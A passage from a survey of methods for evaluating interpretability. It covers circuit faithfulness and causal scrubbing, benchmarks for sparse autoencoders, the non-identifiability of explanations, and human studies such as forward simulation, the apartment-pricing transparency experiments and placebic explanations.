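- Completeness: |F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)| is small for every set K of parts of the circuit.
- Minimality: for every part v of the circuit, there is a set K of other parts such that |F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K and v))| is large.

Faithfulness in this sense only requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model, which is much weaker than requiring it to describe accurately what the model does.

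An example from the paper shows why the other two criteria are needed. Suppose a model has two identical routes to the answer, and either is enough for a score of 3. An explanation that names only the first route is perfectly faithful, because it also scores 3. But if the tester removes that route from both the model and the explanation, the model still scores 3 through the second route, while the explanation has nothing left and scores 0. This gap of 3 shows that the explanation is incomplete. If the explanation names both routes, removing part of the first changes the score only if the tester has already removed the second. Minimality therefore allows the tester to remove other parts first.

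GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads, performance fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

The final circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance, with a score within 0.46 of the model's. Every head changed the score by at least 1% of its original value for some choice of K. Completeness was harder to establish because the circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a worst-case search found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's score. Most of the subsets found by this search mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious meaning. The model can evidently do the task in ways that the explanation does not cover.

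A worse explanation would have scored better on faithfulness alone. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads and without two heads that push against the right name, had a gap of only 0.1, but random removals made it much easier to show that this circuit was incomplete. The figure of 87% also depends on parts outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers, the network's other main type of layer, intact throughout, and the model cannot do the task if every MLP layer after the first is knocked out.

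Wang and colleagues also used the explanation to make a prediction. If the model finds the answer by discarding a repeated name, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", which repeats the correct name, raised the share of cases in which the model rated the wrong name as more likely from 0.7% to 23.4%. Inserting a sentence about John instead, who was already mentioned twice, lowered the share to 0.4%. This is the kind of prediction about new conditions that Lee and colleagues require. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit, and that they do not fully understand what the heads do on them.

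### Necessity, sufficiency and the replacement value

Barez and colleagues put the most common tests into a standard form. For a set of parts S and a performance score averaged over many inputs:

necessity = 1 − (score with S replaced) / (score of the intact model)

sufficiency = (score with everything except S replaced) / (score of the intact model)

The circuit for names has a sufficiency of 0.87, if we ignore the layers that Wang and colleagues did not alter. The name movers have a necessity of only 0.05, even though they normally do most of the copying. A low necessity can therefore mean that a part does nothing or that it has a substitute. A score can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Replacing either of the two heads that make the right name less likely improves performance, so each has a negative necessity.

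A third score, specificity, is the replacement's effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on the target and on a set of control behaviours. It depends heavily on the choice of controls. If replacing S changes the target score by 0.6 and each of two control scores by 0.1, specificity is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. With ten such controls, the same replacement has a specificity of 0.6 / 1.6, or about 0.38.

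Barez and colleagues recommend comparing a circuit's necessity and sufficiency with those of randomly chosen parts of the network with the same total size. They report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

All these scores depend on what the tester puts in place of the original activity. Suppose a component outputs 2 on every input, and the next component needs that 2 to work properly. Setting the output to zero cuts the model's score from 0.9 to 0.2, so the component's necessity is 1 − 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.78. Setting it to its mean, which is also 2, changes nothing, so its necessity is 0. The first test gives a high score to a component that carries no information about the input. That score would be right for an engineer deciding whether to delete the component to save computing time, but it would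 mislead someone looking for where the model processes the names.

The mean can mislead in the same way. Suppose another component outputs −1 on half of the inputs and +1 on the rest, and the next component squares whatever it receives. The square is always 1, so no information gets through. But the mean is 0, a value that never occurs in normal operation, and its square is 0. If that also cuts the score to 0.2, the component appears necessary. Using its output from a randomly chosen other input would keep the square at 1:

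| Component | Necessity with zero | Necessity with the mean | Necessity with another input's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always outputs 2 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Outputs −1 or +1, later squared | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0 |

*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 proposal from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, recommends the last option, known as resampling. When researchers call a part unimportant, they usually mean that it carries no relevant information about the particular input. Resampling tests that claim most directly because the part still behaves normally, but its activity is no longer connected to the input.

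Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, so they used means. In every sentence of the original task, one name occurs twice, so an average over those sentences would have preserved the signal that a name is repeated. They instead averaged over sentences with three different names, separately for each sentence template so that the grammar stayed the same. This removes the information about names and repetition but keeps other information, such as that a verb comes next.

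### Causal scrubbing

Tests of necessity and sufficiency check where a computation takes place. They do not test the rest of the explanation, such as the claim that certain heads detect a repeated name and do nothing else. Redwood Research designed causal scrubbing to test a whole hypothesis at once. A hypothesis about what each part of the network computes implies that many activations are interchangeable, so the tester exchanges all of them and checks whether the network still works.

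Suppose a small network receives three numbers and should answer "yes" if the first or the second is greater than 3. According to the hypothesis, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two results, and part C, which also feeds into D, is irrelevant. The test works backwards from the output:

1. Choose a random input, say (5, 6, 7). The correct answer is "yes".
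2. If the hypothesis is right, D's activity matters only because it represents "yes" or "no". Choose another random input with the same answer, say (8, 0, 4), and work out D's activity for that input instead.
3. D needs activity from A, B and C. For A, choose a random input whose first number is above 3, as the 8 is, say (6, 1, 2). For B, choose one whose second number is not above 3, as the 0 is not, say (1, 2, 9). For C, choose any input at all.
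4. A should use only the first number, so give it the 6 and take the other two numbers from yet another random input. Give B the 2 and fill in its other numbers in the same way.
5. Run the three parts on these inputs, pass the results to D, and compare the network's final answer with the correct answer for (5, 6, 7).
6. Repeat with new random choices and average the results.

If the hypothesis is right, the average performance should match the intact network's. Suppose instead that A checks whether the first number is greater than 4. With random digits from 0 to 9, one in six of the numbers above 3 is a 4. A would treat the 4 as too small, and whenever B's check was also negative, the network would wrongly answer "no". The score would fall, showing that the hypothesis was wrong. But if the data contained no 4s, the two versions of A would behave identically and the test could not distinguish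 them.

Redwood Research applied the method to a small network that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. An earlier analysis had suggested that two heads check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, while a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it has opened. The team scored the results from 0%, for a network whose answers have been shuffled, to 100%, for the intact one. Adding an account of how the first two heads work gave 88%, adding one for the third head gave 84%, and adding both gave 72%.

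The team also studied how a two-layer language model continues repeated text, for example by predicting "Potter" after "Harry" when the full name has appeared earlier. The standard account of this mechanism recovered only 35% of performance. A revised account recovered 86% by letting the relevant heads compare three consecutive pieces of text instead of one and allowing information to take some additional routes.

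These percentages can be compared only between explanations of similar detail. A more specific hypothesis permits more exchanges, so it has more chances to fail. The hypothesis that everything in the network matters permits no exchanges, so it scores 100% without explaining anything.

A false hypothesis can also pass the test. If two features always occur together in the data, the test cannot detect that a researcher has mistaken one for the other. A hypothesis may also omit parts of the network that suppress a behaviour. Scrambling those parts can improve performance enough to hide other omissions. That may be why the gap was so small for the smaller circuit for names, which left out the two heads that make the right name less likely. To expose important omissions, Redwood Research suggests letting an opponent add whatever details would change the hypothesis's score the most.

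Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, wrote a few months later that it was unclear what the percentages meant. A result of 95% might have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but a lower result could mean either that the explanation was useful or that it was "so wrong as to be basically useless". In a later review, Shlegeris still considered the measure the most reasonable available, but concluded that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of any network beyond toy examples. The team had by then given up interpretability research, partly because of these results. Another researcher replied that explanations of some very small networks, including one that does modular arithmetic, had passed the test quite well.

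Causal scrubbing makes replacements that, according to the explanation, should not change the output. A related test, the interchange intervention, makes replacements that should change the output in a predicted way. For example, when Lindsey and colleagues substituted "California" for "Texas", the model answered "Sacramento". Geiger (2025) describes both tests, along with activation patching and sparse autoencoders, in terms of causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model accurately summarizes a more detailed one. This helps researchers see that different methods test similar claims, but they still have to choose which claim to test.

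### Networks with a known answer

Researchers can check the tests themselves on networks whose mechanism they already know. Tracr, a tool from 2023, translates a short program written by a person directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The program serves as an answer key, so a method for finding circuits is wrong if it returns parts that the program does not use. However, compiled weights look quite unlike those that training produces. InterpBench, from 2024, reduces this problem by training networks to use a specified circuit while preventing the other parts from affecting the output. These networks are more realistic, and a method that fails on them has a serious fault. But they are still small and unusually tidy, so a method can succeed on them and still fail on a language model with backup heads that arose during training.

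The opposite check uses a network that has learned nothing. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, and another language model labelled the features. The usual test of such labels is how well they predict when a feature will be active on new text, and these labels scored about as well as those for trained models.

Autoencoders trained on random networks can get high labelling scores because even a random network turns different words into different activations. An autoencoder can find a feature that responds to "navy" and "azure", so "shades of blue" will describe it well. The label is true of the text that activates the feature, but it doesn't describe anything the network has learned, because the network is untrained. A trained model's labelling score should therefore count as evidence of what the model has learned only to the extent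 that it exceeds a random model's score. Researchers drew the same lesson earlier from saliency maps that looked much the same after they scrambled a network's weights.

### What better scores are worth

Sparse autoencoders have their own standard measure, which Barez and colleagues call loss recovery. The tester replaces the network's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and checks how much the model's prediction error, or loss, increases:

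loss recovery = (loss with reconstruction − loss with ablation) / (original loss − loss with ablation)

The ablation again requires choosing what replaces the activations. Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and the reconstruction raises it to 3.4. If setting the activations to zero raises the loss to 10, the recovery is 6.6 / 7, or 94%. If setting them to their mean raises it only to 5, the recovery is 1.6 / 2, or 80%. The same autoencoder therefore scores higher when the ablation does more damage. Neither figure measures whether people can understand or use the features.

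Three benchmarks from 2025 compare methods on a wider range of tasks. MIB tests how well methods find the circuit for a task and how well they locate a variable inside the network, such as the result of an intermediate step. Methods that estimate the importance of connections from gradients, or learn which connections can be removed, did best at finding circuits. A method trained with labelled examples did best at locating variables, and the features of sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons.

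AxBench tests whether a method can detect a given concept in a text or steer a model towards it. It found that prompts steer models better than interpretability methods do. For detection, one of the best methods was a very simple one, which subtracts the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either task.

SAEBench tests most directly whether easily computed proxies, such as reconstruction, can be trusted. It scores sparse autoencoders on these proxies and on more practical tasks, such as removing information about gender from a classifier that should predict only a person's profession. Better proxy scores did not reliably bring better results on the tasks. One design, which nests small dictionaries of features inside larger ones, did slightly worse than other designs on the proxies, so a researcher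 choosing by reconstruction would have rejected it, but it was substantially better at keeping concepts separate.

This directly supports Doshi-Velez and Kim's warning that a formal measure needs validation before anyone optimizes it. But it doesn't quite meet their condition, because most of the practical tasks are also automatic and none of the three benchmarks measures whether a person understands the explanation.

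The benchmarks have not produced an agreed standard either. Barez and colleagues (2026) cite all three but still find that researchers use incompatible measures, select favourable examples and omit simple baselines. They propose that every method report five things: whether its importance scores match the measured effects, how much of the behaviour it covers, how stable it is, whether the parts it identifies cause the behaviour, and whether people can use the result. They admit that testing all five may require too many resources for large studies and that the thresholds for success would be somewhat arbitrary.

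### When several mechanisms pass the same test

Two different explanations can both pass every available test, a more basic problem that a stricter benchmark would not solve. For example, the model that translates "the doctor" as "el doctor" might score the masculine "el" as u + v, where u is 1 if the text mentions a doctor and v is 1 if it mentions a man. One explanation is that the model adds a "doctor" feature and a "man" feature. But we can also describe the same activity using p = u + v and q = u − v, in which case the explanation is that the model reads a single feature, p, and ignores q.

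Both descriptions give the right output on every input. The pair u and v is necessary and sufficient for the score, and so is p by itself. p is better by the minimality criterion because it is a single feature. But to stop the model from inferring gender from profession, an engineer needs to change u without changing v, and an explanation in terms of p gives no way to do that.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term "equivalence class" for a set of explanations that the available evidence cannot tell apart. A quantity is identifiable if it is the same in every explanation in the class. In this example, the model's output is identifiable but its list of features is not. More varied evidence can make the class smaller. Sentences about male nurses and female doctors would show that u and v can change separately and correspond to things people have words for. Joshi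 and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that many explanations can fit the same network. They enumerated every candidate explanation for small networks that compute simple logical functions, which is impossible for a language model. Several different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could support several interpretations. When they started from candidate algorithms instead, several algorithms fitted the same network, and one algorithm could fit different parts of it. The counts do not carry over to language models because these networks are tiny. But a larger network has more parts that could stand in for one another, and researchers can test only a small fraction of the candidate explanations.

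Real language models show signs of the same problem. *Position*, a separate paper on causal claims (Lin and Liu, 2026), describes work by Makelov and colleagues, who changed a model's activity along what seemed to be the direction for a known feature and got the expected change in behaviour. Activating a direction at right angles to the first had the same effect, so the experiment had not shown that the first direction was responsible. *Position* also cites Leask and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one, and many apparently basic features could be broken down further. If the features found depend on the autoencoder's size, researchers cannot assume that they are the ones the model itself uses.

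### Stating assumptions, or settling for usefulness

Lin and Liu want researchers to admit this openly. Their slogan is "Validation is not identification": showing that a replacement changed the output is different from showing why that change singles out one mechanism. They ask anyone who makes a causal claim about a network to

- state in the abstract that the claim is causal,
- name the strategy that is supposed to establish it,
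- list the assumptions it needs,
- test at least one of them, and
- explain how the conclusion would change if they failed.

Lin and Liu take the idea from econometrics, where researchers still argue about causes but are expected to state the assumptions behind their conclusions. They list three assumptions for activation patching: the chosen parts account for all the causal routes, the replacement does not activate routes that are normally inactive, and the performance score captures the behaviour of interest. These assumptions can fail in practice, as the second does with the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

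Lin and Liu's evidence about current practice is weaker. In ten papers they chose themselves, they found no section devoted to such assumptions, and eight papers wholly or partly treated a validation score as if it established the cause. One person assigned these ratings. Two people then rated 30 papers using only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not know what the main texts contained. They also agreed poorly on whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions. The verdict on Wang and colleagues seems too harsh. Lin and Liu record no attempt to falsify the claim about the circuit, but Wang and colleagues made one when they searched for the worst subset, and they reported that the circuit failed this test.

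Joshi and colleagues make a similar demand but focus on matching claims to evidence. They distinguish three levels, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example. If activity in a layer predicts refusals, researchers may say that refusal can be read from that layer. If changing the activity changes how often the model refuses, they may say that the intervention works under the tested conditions, but not that they have found the refusal mechanism or that it will withstand new attempts to trick the model. A claim about what would have made the model refuse one particular request needs stronger evidence still. Joshi and colleagues find that researchers often make claims at a higher level than their evidence supports.

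Many engineers would reply that they do not need a unique explanation. If changing a component makes a model safer, it hardly matters whether another description of the component fits equally well. Shlegeris takes this view and now recommends judging work on model internals by its results on practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have used methods without any guarantee of uniqueness to teach chess grandmasters new ideas and to make models refuse requests. They argue that causal assumptions help to predict when these methods will keep working under new conditions.

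Which side is right depends on whether the engineer can test the model under the conditions in which it will be used. An engineer who edits a translation model and can check it on every kind of sentence it will receive may not need to know whether the edited feature meant "doctor" or "man". But if the important sentences are ones nobody thought to check, whether the repair works on them depends on which description is correct. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted explanations for such cases.

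Usefulness is also a difficult standard to meet. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents tools that read a language model's activations, and asked the agents to predict how changes to a prompt would affect the model's behaviour. These agents did no better than others that had only read the transcript. The tools' descriptions may still have been accurate, since an accurate description would not improve predictions if it only repeated what the transcript already made clear.

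## Human studies on simplified tasks

A reader can learn nothing new from an accurate explanation, so researchers also measure what people can do with an explanation that they could not do without it. They often recruit students or online workers to do a simplified task, an approach Doshi-Velez and Kim call human-grounded evaluation.

### Choosing an explanation and spotting an intruder

In a binary forced choice, participants see two explanations of the same prediction and pick the one they think is better. Each explanation's score is the share of participants who pick it, and guessing would give about 50%. The bank's refused applicants, for example, might compare "You live in a listed postcode" with the false remark about irregular income. The false remark would score higher if most of them preferred it, so the test measures plausibility. Researchers have to vary which explanation comes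 first and keep the two similar in length and polish, because these differences may otherwise affect the choice.

An intrusion test asks people to find the item that doesn't belong, so each question has a correct answer. Chang and colleagues designed it in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009) for topic models, which sort the vocabulary of a large collection of documents into topics, each a list of words with probabilities. A participant sees six words in random order. Five are the most probable words of one topic, and the sixth is an intruder from another. If the words are "loan, debt, violin, bank, credit, interest", almost everyone will pick "violin". If the topic is incoherent, people have to guess, and one in six will be right by chance. The intruder must be a common word in its own topic, or participants could spot it because it is rare. In a second version, participants see part of a document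 alongside four topics and pick the topic that doesn't belong to the document.

Chang and colleagues found that models that better predicted unseen documents sometimes had topics that made less sense to people, so a researcher who chose by the prediction score could have picked the less readable model. But a topic can also be coherent and still describe the documents badly, which only the second version of the test can detect.

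### Predicting the model's output

In forward simulation, a participant sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and answers a question about how changing the input would change the output. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose asking what change would produce a different output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, show participants an edited input and ask for the new output, because this is easier to do on a large scale. In both designs, the score is the share of correct answers.

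That share means little without a comparison group, or an earlier round, in which people see the same examples without explanations. Even this comparison can mislead if participants can predict the model just by knowing the right answer. Suppose a model with two possible outputs is right 90% of the time, and participants always predict the answer they believe to be correct. On their own they know the correct answer in 70% of cases. After reading an essay about the subject, which doesn't mention the model, they know it in 90%. If their errors are unrelated to the model's, they predict its output in 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of cases without the essay and 82% with it:

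| Test cases | Correct predictions without the essay | With the essay | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right in 90% | 66% | 82% | 16 points |
| Model right in 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The essay appears to explain the model until the researchers choose test cases so that the model gets half of them wrong. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, gives the same warning about explanations from a method that uses no information about a model's internals.

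Hase and Bansal balanced their cases in this way and added two more controls. They tested forward simulation on inputs other than the explained ones, because an explanation often reveals the output, as LIME does by displaying the model's predicted probability. They also required an answer for every input, since a method could otherwise score well by covering only a few easy cases. Counterfactual tests must also account for how often the edits change the output, because if 80% of them leave it unchanged, a participant who always answers "no change" scores 80%.

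The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some predicted whether a neural network would classify a film review as positive, and others predicted whether a network would classify a person's income as above $50,000. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions.

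The researchers compared five methods: LIME; Anchor, which gives rules that nearly guarantee the output; a prototype method, which shows a similar typical case; a decision boundary method, which shows step-by-step edits to the input that change the output; and a composite of the other four. Before seeing the explanations, students were right in 62.7% of cases for reviews and 70.7% for incomes. The table shows the change in accuracy afterwards, in percentage points. Each response is counted once by subject (reviews or incomes) and again by type of test.

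| Method | Reviews | Incomes | Forward tests | Counterfactual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only LIME's change on incomes and the prototype method's change on counterfactual tests were statistically significant. With 20 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, we would expect one significant result by chance, so the evidence even for these two is modest. The study also can't show that the other methods are useless, because its margins of error, between 8 and 13 points, were wide enough to hide an improvement that would matter in practice.

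### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Hase and Bansal's students had to infer how a network worked, but Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, gave participants the complete rules and measured how easily they could apply them. The rules recommended meals or medicines to imaginary aliens, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. A rule might recommend vegetables or dairy if the alien was grumpy and the weather rainy. Participants predicted the recommendation, checked whether a given one followed from the rules, or decided whether changing one fact would change the result of that check.

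The researchers analysed data from 367 of the 900 online workers they recruited, excluding the rest mainly for failing practice questions. They varied the number and length of the rules, how often conditions recurred, and the number of new concepts, such as a named combination of several conditions. Each additional concept added about 6 seconds to the time workers took to answer correctly, while each additional line added about 1 second. Repeating conditions had no statistically significant effect.

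These results partly answer Doshi-Velez and Kim's question about whether it helps to define new cognitive chunks. Participants were about 8 to 13 seconds faster when the conditions were written into the rules than when the conditions were named and defined separately. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suspect that separate definitions made the text harder to scan, which a better layout might fix. In these experiments, one new concept added roughly as much time as five or six extra lines, and a researcher who judged rule lists by their number of lines would miss this added time.

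None of the variations had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy ahead of speed, so people probably took longer over hard explanations instead of making more errors. A doctor with only a minute to spare could not take longer. The exclusions also limit the finding about what slows people down to those who could already handle such rules.

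People who have learned one explanation well may also apply it where it doesn't hold. Someone who knows how a model predicts heart disease may expect a diabetes model to give chest pain the same weight as the heart disease model does. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, therefore explain a second model by showing how its weights differ from the first model's. In their user studies, participants understood the second model and remembered the factors better with these explanations than with separate ones, but the explanations also took more mental effort.

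### Transparent models and missed mistakes

Predicting a model's output is useful if it helps people decide when to trust the model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 online workers, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and half the participants could see its formula. Everyone saw the same apartments with the same predictions, so any difference between groups had to come from how the model was presented.

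In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The version published in 2021 gives these average errors for ten ordinary apartments:

| Model as shown | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance between own estimate and the model's | Error in estimating the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible formula | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
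| Eight features, visible formula | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, hidden formula | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, hidden formula | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

Showing participants the short formula made the model much easier to predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely and estimated prices no better. The model was hardest to predict when participants saw the long formula, even though that formula contained everything they needed to work out the exact answer. Having a model helped participants estimate prices much better, but they would have done better still by copying its predictions.

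The researchers then included apartments that the model overpriced. Because the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, it set far too high a price for a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. All participants could see the numbers of rooms, but those who could also see the formula corrected the price less than those who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. For a less unusual apartment with two bathrooms, the groups stayed about equally close to the model's prediction.

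This finding is awkward for the argument from incompleteness, because the formula left out something that people know about homes, and seeing the formula should have helped them notice the omission. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why it didn't. The figures may have distracted participants from the odd apartment, and participants who correctly guessed the model's high prediction may have anchored on it, adjusting too little from the number they had already seen. If they did anchor, being good at predicting the model contributed to the mistake.

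In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and the harm from transparency disappeared. The fourth experiment removed the step of guessing the model's prediction. The harm returned, so anchoring on that guess cannot be the whole explanation. It largely disappeared again for participants who were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms.

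The transparent formula did help the researchers find the flaw. They designed the apartment with three bathrooms after seeing how much weight the model gave to bathrooms, and note that an opaque model would have required much more analysis. The argument from incompleteness may therefore hold for people who search a model for faults, but not for those who use it to price one apartment after another. The study also tested only one kind of model, and its participants were laypeople, whereas an experienced estate agent might have noticed the bathrooms.

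### Explanations that only look like reasons

Hase and Bansal asked people to rate explanations, which is much easier than testing what people can do with them. They found no evidence that the ratings predicted how much an explanation helped in counterfactual tests. Students rated the composite explanations among the best, although these did not clearly improve the students' predictions.

One possible reason is that people respond to the mere form of an explanation. In an experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), someone asked to go first at a photocopier "because I have to make copies". Everyone in the queue had to make copies, but for a small request this reason worked about as well as a real one. Explanations like this, which resemble reasons but add no information, are called placebic. An actionable explanation, by contrast, gives people something they can use in later cases.

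*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared two kinds of explanation in a chess lesson. Online workers practised on up to ten puzzles with a computer assistant and then solved up to five without it. One group received no explanations. A second received placebic ones, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third received actionable ones, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". (A fork attacks two pieces at once.) The score for a puzzle was 1 / √(moves × seconds), so fast solutions with few moves scored best.

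During practice, the placebic group had the highest average score, 0.130, and the group without explanations had the lowest, 0.119. In the test, the averages were 0.129 with actionable explanations, 0.102 with placebic ones and 0.110 with none. For a solution in two moves, a score of 0.129 corresponds to about 30 seconds and a score of 0.102 to about 48 seconds. Only the difference between the actionable and placebic groups was statistically significant. That result is based on 208 of 371 attempts, because the researchers discarded attempts that were unfinished, very slow or full of errors.

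Satisfaction did not differ significantly among the groups, even between people who received explanations and people who did not. These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that most explanations raise satisfaction whatever their quality. The researchers suspect that the explanations annoyed participants because part of the screen blurred whenever one appeared.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, repeated the comparison with 189 people and a different task. Participants chose the age at which imaginary Americans should claim their public pension, called Social Security. Claiming later brings higher monthly payments for fewer years. A placebic explanation stated that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most money, while an actionable one added that the person would live long and should therefore wait. In the test, without explanations, the average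 errors were:

| Explanations during practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 years |
| Placebic | 3.05 years |
| Actionable | 2.52 years |

The actionable group did significantly better than the placebic group. Its advantage over the group without explanations was significant for the bonus payments people earned but not for the error in years. The two explanation groups were equally satisfied with the assistant, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. The researchers could establish neither a difference nor equality in participants' ratings of how well the practice had prepared them and how much the explanations had helped.

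Still, people who gave higher scores on these two ratings made smaller errors, with correlations of −0.39 and −0.32. They may have noticed that they had learned something, or doing well may have made them rate more generously. A survey with only the question about satisfaction with the assistant would not have revealed the difference between the explanations.

Both experiments lack a control that Hase and Bansal insisted on. The model's answer was always the right answer, so a participant who learned chess tactics or pension rules automatically became better at predicting the model. The researchers also wrote the explanations themselves. The results therefore show that people learn more from informative explanations than from empty phrases, and that their satisfaction may not reflect the difference. They don't show whether explanations produced by a machine help people understand that machine.

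Testing people may correct their impressions of how well they understand a model. Chromik and colleagues, cited in *Beyond Satisfaction*, found that people given explanations of single predictions overrated their understanding, then lowered their ratings after a test. Rozenblit and Keil found the same illusion in people's understanding of zips and flush toilets.

### Precision and generality

Language models can write explanations for nearly any answer, so one explanation can be tested on many altered questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen et al., 2023) uses two numbers to measure counterfactual simulatability, which is how well a reader can use an explanation to predict the model's answers to such questions. Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. If it answers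 "no", the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the model is right about penguins.

For each altered question, a person uses the explanation to predict the model's answer or decides that the explanation doesn't settle it. Only the settled questions count:

precision = share of settled questions on which the person's prediction matches the model's answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of settled questions

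If "all birds can fly" settles questions about sparrows, hawks, penguins and ostriches, and the model answers all four correctly, the explanation's precision is 2 / 4 = 0.5. "Eagles have strong wings" might correctly settle questions about golden eagles and bald eagles, and no others. Its precision would be 1, but if the similarity of those two questions is 0.9, its generality is only 0.1. Researchers need both numbers because an explanation can have perfect precision while covering only a narrow range of questions.

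Chen and colleagues found that explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had low precision, and that more plausible explanations were not more precise. Training a model to write explanations that people approve of may therefore not make its behaviour easier to predict. Both models are old, so the scores may not carry over to current ones. Precision also differs from uplift, because it doesn't take into account how well people predict without the explanation. For example, someone who knows about birds could have predicted a competent model's answers about them without reading its explanations.

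### Language models as participants

Paying participants to make predictions about thousands of altered questions is expensive, so some researchers use a language model instead. In *ALMANACS*, a predictor model reads examples of another model's behaviour on yes-or-no questions, together with explanations, and predicts that model's behaviour on new questions. The new questions differ systematically from the examples, so the predictor cannot succeed just by interpolating between answers it has already seen. Averaged over all topics, none of the explanation methods led to better predictions than giving the predictor no explanation.

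Whether such a result applies to people depends on how closely language models imitate them. Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychological experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models did in almost every experiment. Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, object that small changes in wording can greatly change a question's meaning for people without a matching change in a language model's answers. They found this even with Centaur. An experimenter who uses a language model to test a new kind of explanation faces a similar problem, because the model has to respond as people would to something that nobody has yet tested on people.

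Both papers concern psychological experiments in general. The apartment experiments illustrate a difficulty more specific to explanations. People did worst at predicting the model's output when they could see all eight terms of its formula. A current language model would probably do the sum, and its success would make the presentation that people found hardest to use look excellent. Response times, Lage and colleagues' main result, also have no obvious equivalent for a machine.

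A language model is a more suitable substitute for people when researchers want to know whether an explanation contains usable information about a model, regardless of who reads it. Even then, the result depends on what the substitute can work out without the explanation. Karvonen and colleagues' AI agents gained no advantage from the tools over reading the transcript, but the same tools might have helped a person who had no time to read all of it, or might have overwhelmed them. Researchers would have to give people the same task to find out.

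## Human studies on real decisions

Application-grounded evaluation measures whether explanations help people do their jobs, which rarely involve predicting a model's output. For example, it might test whether explanations help a doctor diagnose a patient, or help a fraud analyst stop stolen cards without turning away honest customers. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's example, researchers should judge a system that offers homework hints by whether students do better on a later test.

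### What the experiment has to include

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, argue that such an experiment needs

- a real task, scored by what the organization is trying to achieve,
- real data from the place where the system will run,
- users who already do this work, and
- a design that isolates the effect of the explanations, with enough cases to detect it.

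The effect of an explanation is hard to isolate because it usually comes with a prediction, which may account for all of the improvement. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without help, then with a model's prediction, and then with both the prediction and a saliency map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% and then to 88.5%, and the last increase was not statistically significant. Without the prediction-only stage, readers of the study could have credited the map with much of the 6-point gain, although it added less than 1 point. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticize a study by Lundberg and colleagues for lacking this stage. In that study, five anaesthetists used a model with SHAP explanations to judge the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery. It compared their results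 only with their unaided judgement, so it provides no evidence about the effect of the explanations.

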